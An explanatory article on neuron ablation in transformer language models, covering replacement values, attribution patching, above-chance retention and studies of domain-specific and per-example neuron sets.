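# Why language models keep much of their accuracy after targeted neurons are removed

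## How neurons are removed and how the remaining accuracy is measured

Researchers use neuron ablation to find out what the parts of an artificial neural network do. They switch off some of its internal units, called neurons, run the network on a task, and compare its accuracy with that of the intact network. "Ablation" is a surgical term for the removal of tissue. The computer scientist Allen Newell brought it into artificial intelligence in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition, where he said the method works only on systems that keep functioning, if less well, when a part is missing.

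Researchers can switch off the neurons that seem to carry a task in a large language model and find that the model keeps most of its accuracy. Several different internal arrangements would produce that result, and so would a badly designed test. Telling these explanations apart depends on what counts as a neuron, what value replaces its activation, how many neurons are removed, and how far the remaining accuracy is above chance.

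### What a neuron adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token, and each layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats it as a shared space in which the contributions of all components add up. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

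Each layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix, the down-projection, to get a vector of the original length. A neuron is one entry in the long list, after the nonlinear function and before the down-projection. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has about 458,000 neurons.

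Because the last step is a matrix multiplication, the block's output splits exactly into one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁(x)·w₁ + a₂(x)·w₂ + … + aₙ(x)·wₙ

Here aᵢ(x) is the neuron's activation, a single number that changes with the input x, and wᵢ is its output weight vector, a column of the down-projection matrix that stays the same for every input. The neuron adds the product aᵢ(x)wᵢ to the residual stream, so the activation sets how much of that fixed vector is added. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022) examined these terms individually and found that many raise the probability of a recognisable group of words. Ablating neuron i means overwriting aᵢ(x) and leaving the weights unchanged.

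In recent models such as Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, a neuron's activation is a gate that has passed through the nonlinearity, multiplied by a second factor that has not. Some researchers overwrite only the gate. If they set it to a constant other than zero, the activation still varies with the input through the second factor, so the removal is incomplete.

### The steps of an ablation study

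The work begins with a ranking. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, built theirs from pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and need different answers. "The keys on the table" calls for *are*, and "The key on the table" calls for *is*. For every neuron they computed an attribution score:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the alternative) × gradient

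The gradient measures how much the model's preference for *are* over *is* would shift if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron scores high only if it responds differently to the prompts and that difference affects the output. The score is a linear estimate of the effect of replacing the activation. It can be computed for all neurons at once, but it can be inaccurate where the output doesn't change linearly with the activation.

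Researchers then choose the ablation budget, which is the number of neurons to remove. Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Other researchers raise the budget in steps and plot the decline in accuracy. Residual accuracy, the accuracy a model still has after ablation, is hard to interpret without the budget.

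Accuracy should be measured on examples that were not used to rank the units, since any ranking partly reflects chance features of the examples it was based on. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) located the top 1% of units for each grammatical phenomenon on 500 sentence pairs and measured accuracy on another 500. Replacing those units with mean values lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average.

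The same replacement in randomly chosen units caused a 5.82% drop, so most of the targeted drop came from disturbing that many units at all, and only about two points came from the choice of units. To separate these effects, researchers use a matched random control, in which they ablate equally many random neurons, ideally in the same layers, and subtract the resulting damage from that of the targeted ablation.

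### What takes the neuron's place

Researchers commonly overwrite an activation with one of four values. Zero ablation writes 0. Mean ablation writes the neuron's average activation over a reference set of texts. Resampling writes the neuron's activation on another input, picked at random. Counterfactual replacement writes its activation on a paired prompt with a different correct answer, such as one with the singular "key" instead of the plural "keys".

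Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that nothing makes zero a neutral value for the model. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains how zero and mean ablation differ for attention heads, and the same arithmetic applies to neurons. An activation is the sum of its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. If later layers depend on the average, zero ablation does damage unrelated to the input and so overstates the neuron's role in the task. Mean ablation, however, makes a neuron look useless if its only function is to supply a constant.

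Zero and mean ablation have nearly the same effect when neurons' average activations are close to zero. In the grammar experiments, the drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher for Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose mean activations were tiny. The correlation was 0.541 for GPT-2, whose means often differ from zero.

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024), an early comparison of removal methods, also found that different constants gave similar results and that resampled values reduced accuracy much more. The study removed random neurons from the attention layers of two older models, OPT-1.3B and Mistral-7B, in steps of 10%. Intact, Mistral-7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time. With half of those neurons overwritten, its accuracy was 51.3% when each neuron was set to its most common value,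 49.7% with means and 48.0% with zeros. With values resampled from random characters, random tokens or generated text, accuracy fell to between 17.9% and 27.0%. OPT-1.3B showed the same pattern in its prediction loss. The constants gave similar results because most of the attention neurons had activations centred on zero. The study excluded MLP neurons because their activation function skews values positive, so the ranking of methods may not apply to them.

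*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two effects of replacing an activation, which helps explain why a realistic value can do more harm than an artificial one. Deletion removes the information the activation carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, either because the new value makes later layers treat the input as a different one or because it conflicts with what other components supply. Only the damage from deletion reflects the neuron's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage. Any extra damage from another value that doesn't depend on the input must then come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much loss as zero, 17.7% as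 much as resampling and 33.0% as much as the mean. These components were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, which are far larger than a neuron, so the proportions could well differ for single neurons.

Counterfactual values came much closer to the best constant in the same experiment. For the median component, the constant caused 88.9% as much loss as the counterfactual value. But counterfactual values depend on the input, so any extra damage they cause is not necessarily spoofing. They can understate the effect of removal, because the paired prompt shares most of its words with the original and the value may carry information that should be gone. They can also overstate it, because the paired prompt points to the wrong answer. Han and colleagues tested three replacements on the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They ranked neurons on one task and tested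 on other tasks of the same kind. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Kind of task | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

Removing the same neurons appears to lower formal reasoning accuracy by either 33 points or 6, depending on the value the researcher substitutes for their activations. Substituting zero lowers accuracy more than substituting the mean in two rows of the table and less in the other two, so no simple correction factor converts one result into the other.

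Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a scale that puts all of these values on one line. Their task has two answers, true and false, and statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. For a given neuron, let m be the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement under test. Writing the value v then amounts to a dose

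λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

At λ = +1 the neuron keeps its original value, and at λ = −1 it takes its partner's value. At λ = 0 its value is halfway between the two and does not push the model towards either answer.

Two invented examples show how zero ablation can go wrong. Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m = 2. On the true statement, Δ is −2 and zero gives a dose of −2, which goes beyond the value for a false statement. On the false statement, Δ is +2 and the dose is +2, which exaggerates the original signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes every statement towards "false", which hurts accuracy on the true half of the test and may help on the false half. If the activations are instead 0 and 2, zero ablation changes nothing on the statement where the neuron is already at 0, even though later layers may be using that 0 to determine the answer.

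The dose also varies between pairs under the other methods. Mean ablation gives an average dose near zero when the reference set is balanced, but single pairs in the data of Ahmad and colleagues received doses as large as 5.1 because the neuron's two activations were close together. Resampling from a balanced pool is equally likely to draw a donor of the same class, which removes almost nothing, or a donor of the opposite class, which works as a counterfactual.

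*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) contains a real case of silent neurons. It identified 188 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B whose gate activations on English text differ from those on six other languages. Setting these gate activations to zero raised the model's loss on English by only 0.011, while setting them to their average on the other languages raised it by 1.466. Zeroing barely changes them because they are already near zero on English text, mostly slightly below it, so a researcher who had tried only zero would have concluded that the model does not need these neurons for English.

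The size of the change alone does not explain the damage done by substituting the other-language average. As a control, the study moved random neurons, equal in number and in the same layers, by the same number of standard deviations. Averaged over all seven languages, this raised the loss by 0.013, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. The control cannot show whether the damage comes from losing the English signal or from the foreign signal that replaces it, which Li and Janson call spoofing.

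### How much accuracy is left

On a multiple-choice test, part of every score comes free. Above-chance retention takes that part out:

above-chance retention = (residual accuracy − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

On a multiple-choice test, the percentage of its original score that a model keeps can overstate how much of its above-chance accuracy remains. Belebele, a reading test, has 900 four-option questions in each language, so chance is 25.0%. The intact Llama-3.1-8B scores 47.0%. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, replacing each language's own neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.94 points on average, to about 42.1%. The model kept nearly 90% of its original score but only about 78% of its margin above chance, which fell from 22.0 points to 17.1. The difference between these percentages grows as the original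 score approaches chance. A model that falls from 30% to 27% on such a test keeps 90% of its score but only 40% of its margin.

The formula has two limits. It can go below zero, which is quite possible with counterfactual values because they push the model towards wrong answers. Like accuracy itself, it also counts only the net change. Across the 6,300 Belebele questions in the seven languages, 612 answers went from right to wrong after the replacement and 301 went from wrong to right. The net loss of 311 correct answers accounts for the 4.94-point drop, but the replacement changed the outcome on 913 questions, more than 14% of the test. Some of those answers were presumably near-guesses that any small change would have flipped.

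Accuracy also ignores every change too small to alter the top answer. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.90 and a rival 0.10, and after the ablation the figures are 0.55 and 0.45. Its accuracy has not moved, though most of its lead is gone. KL divergence registers the shift. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q it is

KL = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

with the sum running over all possible next tokens y. It equals zero when nothing has changed, and about 0.29 in this example (with natural logarithms). Researchers usually average it over many token positions. It counts harmless changes along with harmful ones, so it complements accuracy and cannot replace it.

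### Why a task might survive the loss

The oldest explanation is distributed representation. In the 1980s the connectionists, researchers who modelled thought with networks of simple units, including David Rumelhart, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed that a network codes each item as a pattern over many units and that each unit takes part in many items, so no single unit is essential. They predicted that performance should decline gradually as units are removed, getting somewhat worse on every item rather than failing completely on any. Removing a small number of neurons would leave accuracy high because most of the units that encode each item are still there.

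Redundancy means that several neurons, or groups of neurons, can each support the same output without the others. Accuracy should therefore fall little while at least one group remains, then collapse when the last is removed. A researcher can test for this by removing groups separately and together. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) instead ablates two streams in a transformer variant with several parallel residual streams, restores one, and computes what share of the KL divergence this eliminates. If either stream alone restores most of the original behaviour, the two are redundant, and if both are needed, they are complementary.

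Superposition is the storage of more features than there are neurons, where a feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". The features lie along overlapping directions, so one neuron helps represent several of them. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that setting such a neuron to zero removes its contribution to all of those features at once. The task being tested may lose only part of its signal, while unrelated tasks lose part of theirs. Superposition differs from a distributed code because a network with more neurons than features could still spread each feature over many neurons.

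A model may keep 78% of its margin after losing a few hundred neurons because later layers made up for the loss within the same run, because the ranking picked the wrong neurons, or because too few neurons were removed to matter. More than one of these can be true at once, and high residual accuracy alone does not show which, if any, apply.

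## Removing one neuron in a thousand across 46 tasks

People use partly separate networks of brain regions for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about physical objects and reasoning about other minds. Han and colleagues asked whether large language models divide their neurons in a similar way. They removed about one neuron in a thousand, choosing neurons that mattered for one task, and measured accuracy on other tasks. The models lost about ten times as much accuracy on tasks of the same kind as on tasks of other kinds, but they kept a good part of their ability on both groups of tasks.

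The study uses 46 tasks: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. It covers six open models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that differ in one relevant detail and have different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =". In a physical pair, a hollow rubber duck falls into a bath in one prompt and an iron chain falls into a swimming pool in the other, and the model has to choose between "floats" and "sinks". In a social pair, Ali has either won or lost a competition, and the model has to name Ali's feeling.

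A model gets credit for a pair only if it prefers the right answer on both prompts, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Han and colleagues tested a model on a task only if it got at least 60% of the pairs right. Qwen2.5-72B met that threshold on all 46 tasks and OLMo-2-32B on 35.

### How attribution patching ranks neurons

Researchers can measure a neuron's importance directly with activation patching, making a counterfactual replacement in that neuron alone and recording the change in the output. Each neuron needs its own run, and the largest of the six models has 2.5 million neurons. Attribution patching, the method behind the attribution scores of Han and colleagues, estimates all these effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) did this with only two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and one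 backward pass, which computes gradients.

Han and colleagues compute each score at the last token before the answer, using the gradient of L, the model's raw score for the original answer minus its raw score for the alternative. They add up each neuron's scores over all pairs in the task and keep the neurons with the highest positive totals, up to a thousandth of the model's neurons.

Apart from its sign, the score is the first term of a Taylor expansion. If a neuron's activation changes by δ while everything else stays fixed, L changes by

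ΔL = L′·δ + ½·L″·δ² + …

where L′ is the gradient and L″ measures how fast the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps L′·δ and drops the rest. Take an invented neuron with an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.1. Its score is 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, which means that swapping in the other value should shrink the lead of *are* over *is* by about 0.15.

The dropped terms can be large. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with true patching effects in a small model that completes Python documentation and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The estimates were also about twice as large as the true effects. They were for connections between components, so these results may not carry over to neurons. Ranking connections by the estimates still recovered previously identified circuits better than the slower methods did, averaged over three tasks.

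Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to the second-order term, which they found depends mainly on how later layers respond to the change. Their analysis also shows that the joint effect of ablating a thousand neurons includes an extra term for each pair, which scores computed one neuron at a time leave out. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to keep the right answer ranked first. Replacing one does little, so both may score low, although replacing both would change the answer. *AtP* (2024) describes how scores can also miss an important component when its positive and negative effects on the output cancel.

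The procedure can also miss important neurons. Scores taken at the last token don't count what a neuron does at earlier words, and a neuron that matters for only a few examples may not rank near the top when scores are summed over a thousand. The selected neurons are therefore good candidates, but the list is unlikely to be complete, and any important neuron missing from it remains active during the ablation.

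### Damage within and across domains

Han and colleagues then took the neurons selected on a "source" task and overwrote their values while the model worked on a different "target" task, using counterfactual values from the target task's own alternative prompts. The 46 tasks give 2,070 such pairs. The researchers left out the 46 cases in which source and target are the same, saying these would "trivially show an effect", and they give no figures for them.

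Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when source and target belonged to the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they belonged to different domains. The gap appeared in all six models, with average drops of 18.2 to 26.4 points within domains and 2.1 to 3.8 points across them. The cross-domain ablations are a fairly strict matched control because they remove the same number of neurons, which the same method also picked as important for something.

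Formal reasoning dominates the 25.9-point average drop because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain combinations. If each domain counts equally, the average drop is about 19.1 points. The table lists each domain's loss in percentage points and two estimates of above-chance retention calculated from that loss.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Original accuracy | Loss on other tasks in the domain | Loss on other domains | Retention, from original accuracy | Retention, from 100% |
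|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 85% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 47% | 57% |
| Language | 84% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 65% | 73% |
| Physical | 81% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 71% | 79% |
| Social | 83% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 86% | 89% |

There are two estimates because the starting point is ambiguous. Han and colleagues report original accuracies of 81% to 85%, but they also describe discarding every pair that the intact model got wrong. If they ran the ablations only on the remaining pairs, the intact model starts at 100%. A third reading is possible because the supplement describes ablating the model on the original prompt of each pair, and a score based on that prompt alone would have a chance level of 50%. Starting from 100%, the models would then keep 36% of their margin in formal reasoning and 84% in social reasoning. Under all three readings, the models keep well over half of their margin in language, physical and social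 reasoning, but whether they do so in formal reasoning depends on the reading.

Models can also score below the 25% chance level. When Han and colleagues ran the same tasks on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, it got only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs right, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. A model whose answers don't depend on the difference between the prompts scores close to zero. An ablation that removed a model's sensitivity to that difference could therefore push its score far below 25%, but the averages here stay far above 25%.

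Language neurons are by far the most selective, but removing them does less harm than removing formal reasoning neurons. Removing language neurons causes 44 times as much damage inside their domain as outside it, yet the models keep roughly two thirds to three quarters of their margin on language tasks. The ratio for formal reasoning neurons is about 11. A high ratio can simply mean that the damage outside the domain is tiny. For social reasoning neurons the ratio is 4, and the difference between the damage inside the domain (7.9 points) and outside it (2.0 points) is not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

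Much of the accuracy may survive because most of the target task's own top neurons were never removed. Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks' neuron sets with the Jaccard index, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Two sets of equal size with an index of J share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so a typical same-domain ablation removed only about 23% of the neurons that the method would have selected for the target task, and a typical cross-domain ablation removed about 6%. Given this small overlap, a drop of 32 points on formal tasks is large. The main experiment is also weak evidence of redundancy, because a model doesn't need spare neurons to survive the loss of a quarter of the important ones.

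### More neurons and milder replacements

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment at four ablation budgets in Qwen2.5-32B. This time they weighted the four domains equally, so the loss with 0.1% of neurons removed is 18.3 points rather than 25.9.

| Share of neurons ablated | Approximate number | Loss within domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 885 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 1,769 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
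| 1% | 17,695 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 88,474 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Removing the first 885 neurons lowers the model's accuracy by 15 points, and removing the next 884 lowers it by about 3 more. When a hundred times as many neurons are removed, the damage within the domain less than triples, while the damage to other domains grows about fourteenfold. The most influential and most specialised neurons are evidently near the top of the ranking.

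The gap between the two kinds of damage keeps widening, from about 14 points at the smallest budget to 26 at the largest, so neurons further down the list also contribute something specific to the domain. Even with 5% of its neurons supplying evidence for the wrong answer, the model would keep roughly a quarter of its accuracy above chance if it started from the six-model average of 83%, and about two fifths if it started from 100%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, similarly found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model recall a fact incorrectly.

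This curve could come from many neurons that each contribute a little. It could also come from a mismatch between tasks, since a longer list of the source task's neurons will also include more of the neurons that matter most for the target task. Ablating each task's own neurons at the same four budgets would help separate these explanations, but the study leaves out those combinations.

The replacement value matters at least as much as the share of neurons removed. In the same model, the within-domain loss at 0.1% is 18.3 points with counterfactual values but only about 5 with means or zeros, which preserve roughly 90% or more of the accuracy above chance.

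The selectivity depends much less on the ablation method. With mean ablation, removing formal reasoning neurons lowers accuracy by 8.0 points on other formal tasks and 0.6 points on tasks in other domains. For physical reasoning neurons, the drops are 1.8 and 0.6 points, a threefold difference, though modest in absolute terms. All three methods give similar results for which neurons belong to which kind of task.

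Han and colleagues also give an example of selective damage in free text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and set the top 5% of neurons for one domain to zero while it answered. The model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right when its language neurons were zeroed, and wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions when its physical reasoning neurons were. This is a single question picked as an illustration, but it shows that a model can still produce coherent answers with nearly 90,000 neurons switched off.

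### Grammar units in seven smaller models

The pattern is weaker in an earlier study of grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Each test pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, and the model succeeds if it gives the correct one a higher probability, so chance is 50%. Unlike Han and colleagues, they tested each set of units on the phenomenon used to select it, with new sentences.

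Their units are also different, since they are single entries in the residual stream rather than neurons inside an MLP block. The researchers picked the 1% whose activations differed most in size between correct and incorrect sentences. That criterion detects a response to grammar, but it doesn't measure whether the response affects the output. Attribution patching uses the gradient to account for that effect.

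Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.61 points on average, compared with 1.68 for random units. Accuracy can be at most 50 points above chance, so the loss is at least 15% of that margin. With mean ablation, the difference between these units and random ones shrank to about two points. That comparison needs some care because the "mean" was a single number, averaged over all units in all layers and used for every ablated unit. Mean and zero ablation gave nearly the same results in five of the seven models, so most of the extra accuracy lost when random units were mean-ablated presumably comes from the other two, GPT-2 XL and Gemma, where the shared value was a poor substitute for individual units' normal values.

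Removing more units narrowed the gap between targeted and random ablation. At 0.5% of units, targeted ablation caused a drop of 5.34 points and random ablation a drop of 0.97. At 5%, the drops were 15.17 and 12.72, so the part of the damage due to the choice of units fell from about 4.4 points to 2.5. In Qwen2.5-32B, the corresponding gap kept growing up to 5%. One likely reason for the difference is that an entry in the residual stream mixes contributions from many components, so overwriting a few percent of the entries disturbs almost everything the model computes, whereas removing an MLP neuron takes out only one contribution.

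Results also varied widely across the seven models. Gemma lost 20.91 points when its top 1% of units were set to zero, Mistral lost 12.72, and DeepSeek lost 0.76. Unstable selection probably doesn't explain the small losses. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the sentences for each phenomenon in half and selected units separately on each half, the two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units on average, depending on the phenomenon. Phenomena with more consistent units did not show significantly larger drops. A unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error and still have little influence on whether the model prefers the correct sentence.

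## Neuron sets that change from one example to the next

Han and colleagues used a single list of neurons for each task. That works well if a model uses the same neurons for every example. If it works out "132 - 129" with some neurons and "845 - 17" with others, the list will omit many of the neurons used for any particular answer. The model then keeps much of its accuracy because the researcher removed the wrong neurons or too few.

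In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani ranked neurons separately for each example. Few neurons recurred across the examples of a task, but removing those few cut the models' accuracy by about half on average. For subject-verb agreement, other researchers found that about 200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B account for nearly all of the effect they measured. The two studies differ in their tasks, selection rules and measures of damage, all of which affect the comparison.

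### A separate ranking for each example

Li and Subramani used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logical expressions, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in a short passage, two sets of school science questions (ARC Easy and ARC Challenge), and indirect object identification. In the last task, the model has to name the recipient in sentences like Li and Janson's about Mary, John and the apple. The five models, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, have up to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

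For each of 1,000 examples per task, the researchers kept the top 10% of neurons by attribution score, which is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons. They then formed a task set, S_P, from the neurons that appear in at least a share P of these example sets. Reuse measures how much of a typical example set the task set covers:

reuse at P = average over examples of |S_P ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

Cᵢ is the set for example i, and vertical bars denote the number of neurons in a set. At P = 50%, median reuse was 3.9% under one attribution method and 4.5% under another. It was below 2% at P = 75% and practically zero at P = 85%. These figures are low but above chance. If each example's set were a random tenth of the model's neurons, almost no neuron would appear in half of the sets.

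Sets this large must include many neurons with tiny scores, whose order may be mostly noise. The set sizes that Li and Subramani report allow a rough check of how much this noise matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the task set for addition is 4% as large as an example set when example sets hold 10% of the neurons, and 13% as large when they hold only 1%. For the science questions in ARC Challenge, the task set is about 1% as large as an example set in both cases. Noise among low-ranked neurons could therefore explain part of the low reuse in addition, but it explains little of the low reuse in the science questions.

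### What happens when the recurring neurons are removed

Li and Subramani set the task set's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. As a matched random control, they removed equally many neurons drawn from outside the task set. Necessity is the difference between the two results as a share of the original accuracy:

necessity = (accuracy without the random neurons − accuracy without the task set) / original accuracy

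At P = 50%, removing the task set lowered accuracy more than random removal did. The additional loss averaged 0.49 and 0.50 of the original accuracy under the two attribution methods. Mean ablation gave nearly the same results, 0.49 and 0.45.

The average combines tasks on which ablation removes most of the model's skill with tasks on which it removes almost none. In Gemma 2 2B, necessity ranged from 0.61 to 1.03 for addition, the colour questions and the two sets of science questions, but was near zero for true-or-false expressions and indirect object identification. The model answers only 51% of the true-or-false expressions correctly before ablation, so it has little skill to lose there. The result for indirect object identification is more surprising, because the intact model gets every example right.

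The number of neurons removed doesn't explain the difference. The task set for addition in Gemma 2 2B has about 850 neurons, less than 0.4% of the model's neurons, and removing it eliminates all accuracy on addition. The set for indirect objects is about twice as large, and removing it leaves accuracy unchanged. Tasks with low reuse can evidently lose all their accuracy or none of it.

A further experiment suggests why indirect object identification survives the removal of neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the procedure in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned directions. Accuracy stayed at 100% when they removed the 256 features that recur in at least half of the examples. But when they removed each example's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name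 fell by 12 to 20 nats, so its probability shrank by a factor of at least 160,000.

They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. This is plausible, but the second ablation was roughly four to twelve times as large as the first. Ablating a random set of features of the same size would show how much of the damage comes from the choice of features.

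Using features instead of neurons as the unit raised mean reuse in this model from 9.4% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Reuse stayed between 2% and 5% for the logical expressions and the science questions, so the variation between examples isn't simply a side effect of using neurons.

Necessity also falls sharply as P rises, from about 0.51 at P = 50% to between 0.05 and 0.19 at P = 85%. Few neurons are used by nearly every example, so a high P leaves almost none to remove. Between P = 50% and P = 75% alone, the task sets become five to ten times smaller. The drop in necessity therefore does not show that the neurons most examples share are unimportant. The random control shrinks with the task sets, so it corrects for the damage that any removal would do but not for the smaller number of task neurons removed.

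The choice of attribution method also changes the sets. For the same task, the sets from the two methods had an average Jaccard index of 0.16, so sets of equal size would share about 28% of their neurons. Yet removing either set did about the same damage. Either losing the shared neurons causes most of that damage, or each method finds a different part of a larger group of important neurons. Ablating only the shared neurons would help decide between these explanations.

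### Attention heads and MLP blocks recur in every task

Li and Subramani ran the same analysis with much larger units, treating each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. These recur far more often. To find out whether they belong to a particular task, the researchers also removed the sets of the other five tasks and computed a specificity gap:

specificity gap = accuracy lost on task A without A's set − average accuracy lost on task A without another task's set

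A gap near zero means a task's own set is no more important to it than the sets of unrelated tasks are. The table gives the results with example sets of 10% and P = 50%. The two attribution methods are integrated gradients and relevance patching.

| Units and attribution method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 |
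| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 |
| Heads and blocks, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Heads and blocks, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 |

Much of this contrast follows from the size of the units. An MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B contains 8,192 neurons, so two examples can depend on the same block without sharing any important neurons. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and they make up more than 90% of its task sets under integrated gradients. Removing such a set switches off most of the model's MLP blocks, which would hurt performance on almost any task.

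In Llama-3.2-3B, the same three attention heads and 14 MLP blocks appear in the sets for all six tasks. One head attends mostly to the marker at the beginning of the text, so it is unlikely to do anything specific to one task. Addition is the exception, because removing the components found only in its set eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks, averaged over the models.

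### About 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. Together with their connections, these neurons form a circuit, a set of connected model parts that carries out some behaviour. They used four sentence templates. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer *have* to *has*. For each template, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences with singular and plural subjects, then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

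They measured the logit difference, m, which is the model's raw score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. They then computed two ratios for a circuit C:

faithfulness = (m with only C active − m with no neurons active) / (m of the intact model − m with no neurons active)

completeness = (m without C − m with no neurons active) / (m of the intact model − m with no neurons active)

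A neuron is inactive when it is held at its mean activation. Faithfulness is the fraction of the effect that the circuit produces when all other neurons are inactive, and it should be close to 1. Completeness is the fraction that remains when the circuit's neurons are inactive, and despite its name, it should be close to 0. If the logit difference is 5 in the intact model, 0 with no neurons active, 4.5 with only the circuit active and 0.5 with only the circuit inactive, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

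In Llama-3.1-8B, both measures came close to their ideal values with about 200 neurons per template, out of roughly 458,000 in the model. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. The result depends on which unit they ranked and how they ranked it.

Earlier comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, after the down-projection. Arora and colleagues used the activations before the down-projection, which are neurons in the sense used here, and needed about a hundredth as many units. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons during training. This incentive doesn't apply to the entries of the output vector or to the residual-stream entries that Kryvosheieva and colleagues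 ablated, which may partly explain their weaker results on grammar.

### Relevance patching

The second choice was relevance patching, which Arora and colleagues developed at the same time as Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (*RelP*, 2025). Like attribution patching, it multiplies the difference between a neuron's two activations by a gradient, but it calculates the gradient differently, by treating parts of each nonlinear step as fixed numbers. This changes only the backward calculation, so the model's outputs stay the same.

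SiLU, the nonlinear function in Llama's MLP blocks, illustrates the difference. It multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −1.28, SiLU reaches its minimum of about −0.28, so its gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching would estimate that changing x has no effect. Relevance patching holds σ(x) at its current value of 0.22 and uses that as the gradient. For a change in x from −1.28 to 0, it correctly predicts that the output rises by 1.28 × 0.22 ≈ 0.28.

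The method also treats attention weights and the scaling factors in normalisation layers as fixed. The gated product needs a further correction because both of its factors depend on the block's input. If both factors, g and u, are proportional to the input x, multiplying the gradient of g·u by x gives 2gu, twice the actual product. Relevance patching halves the gradient at this step so that the contributions add up to the output.

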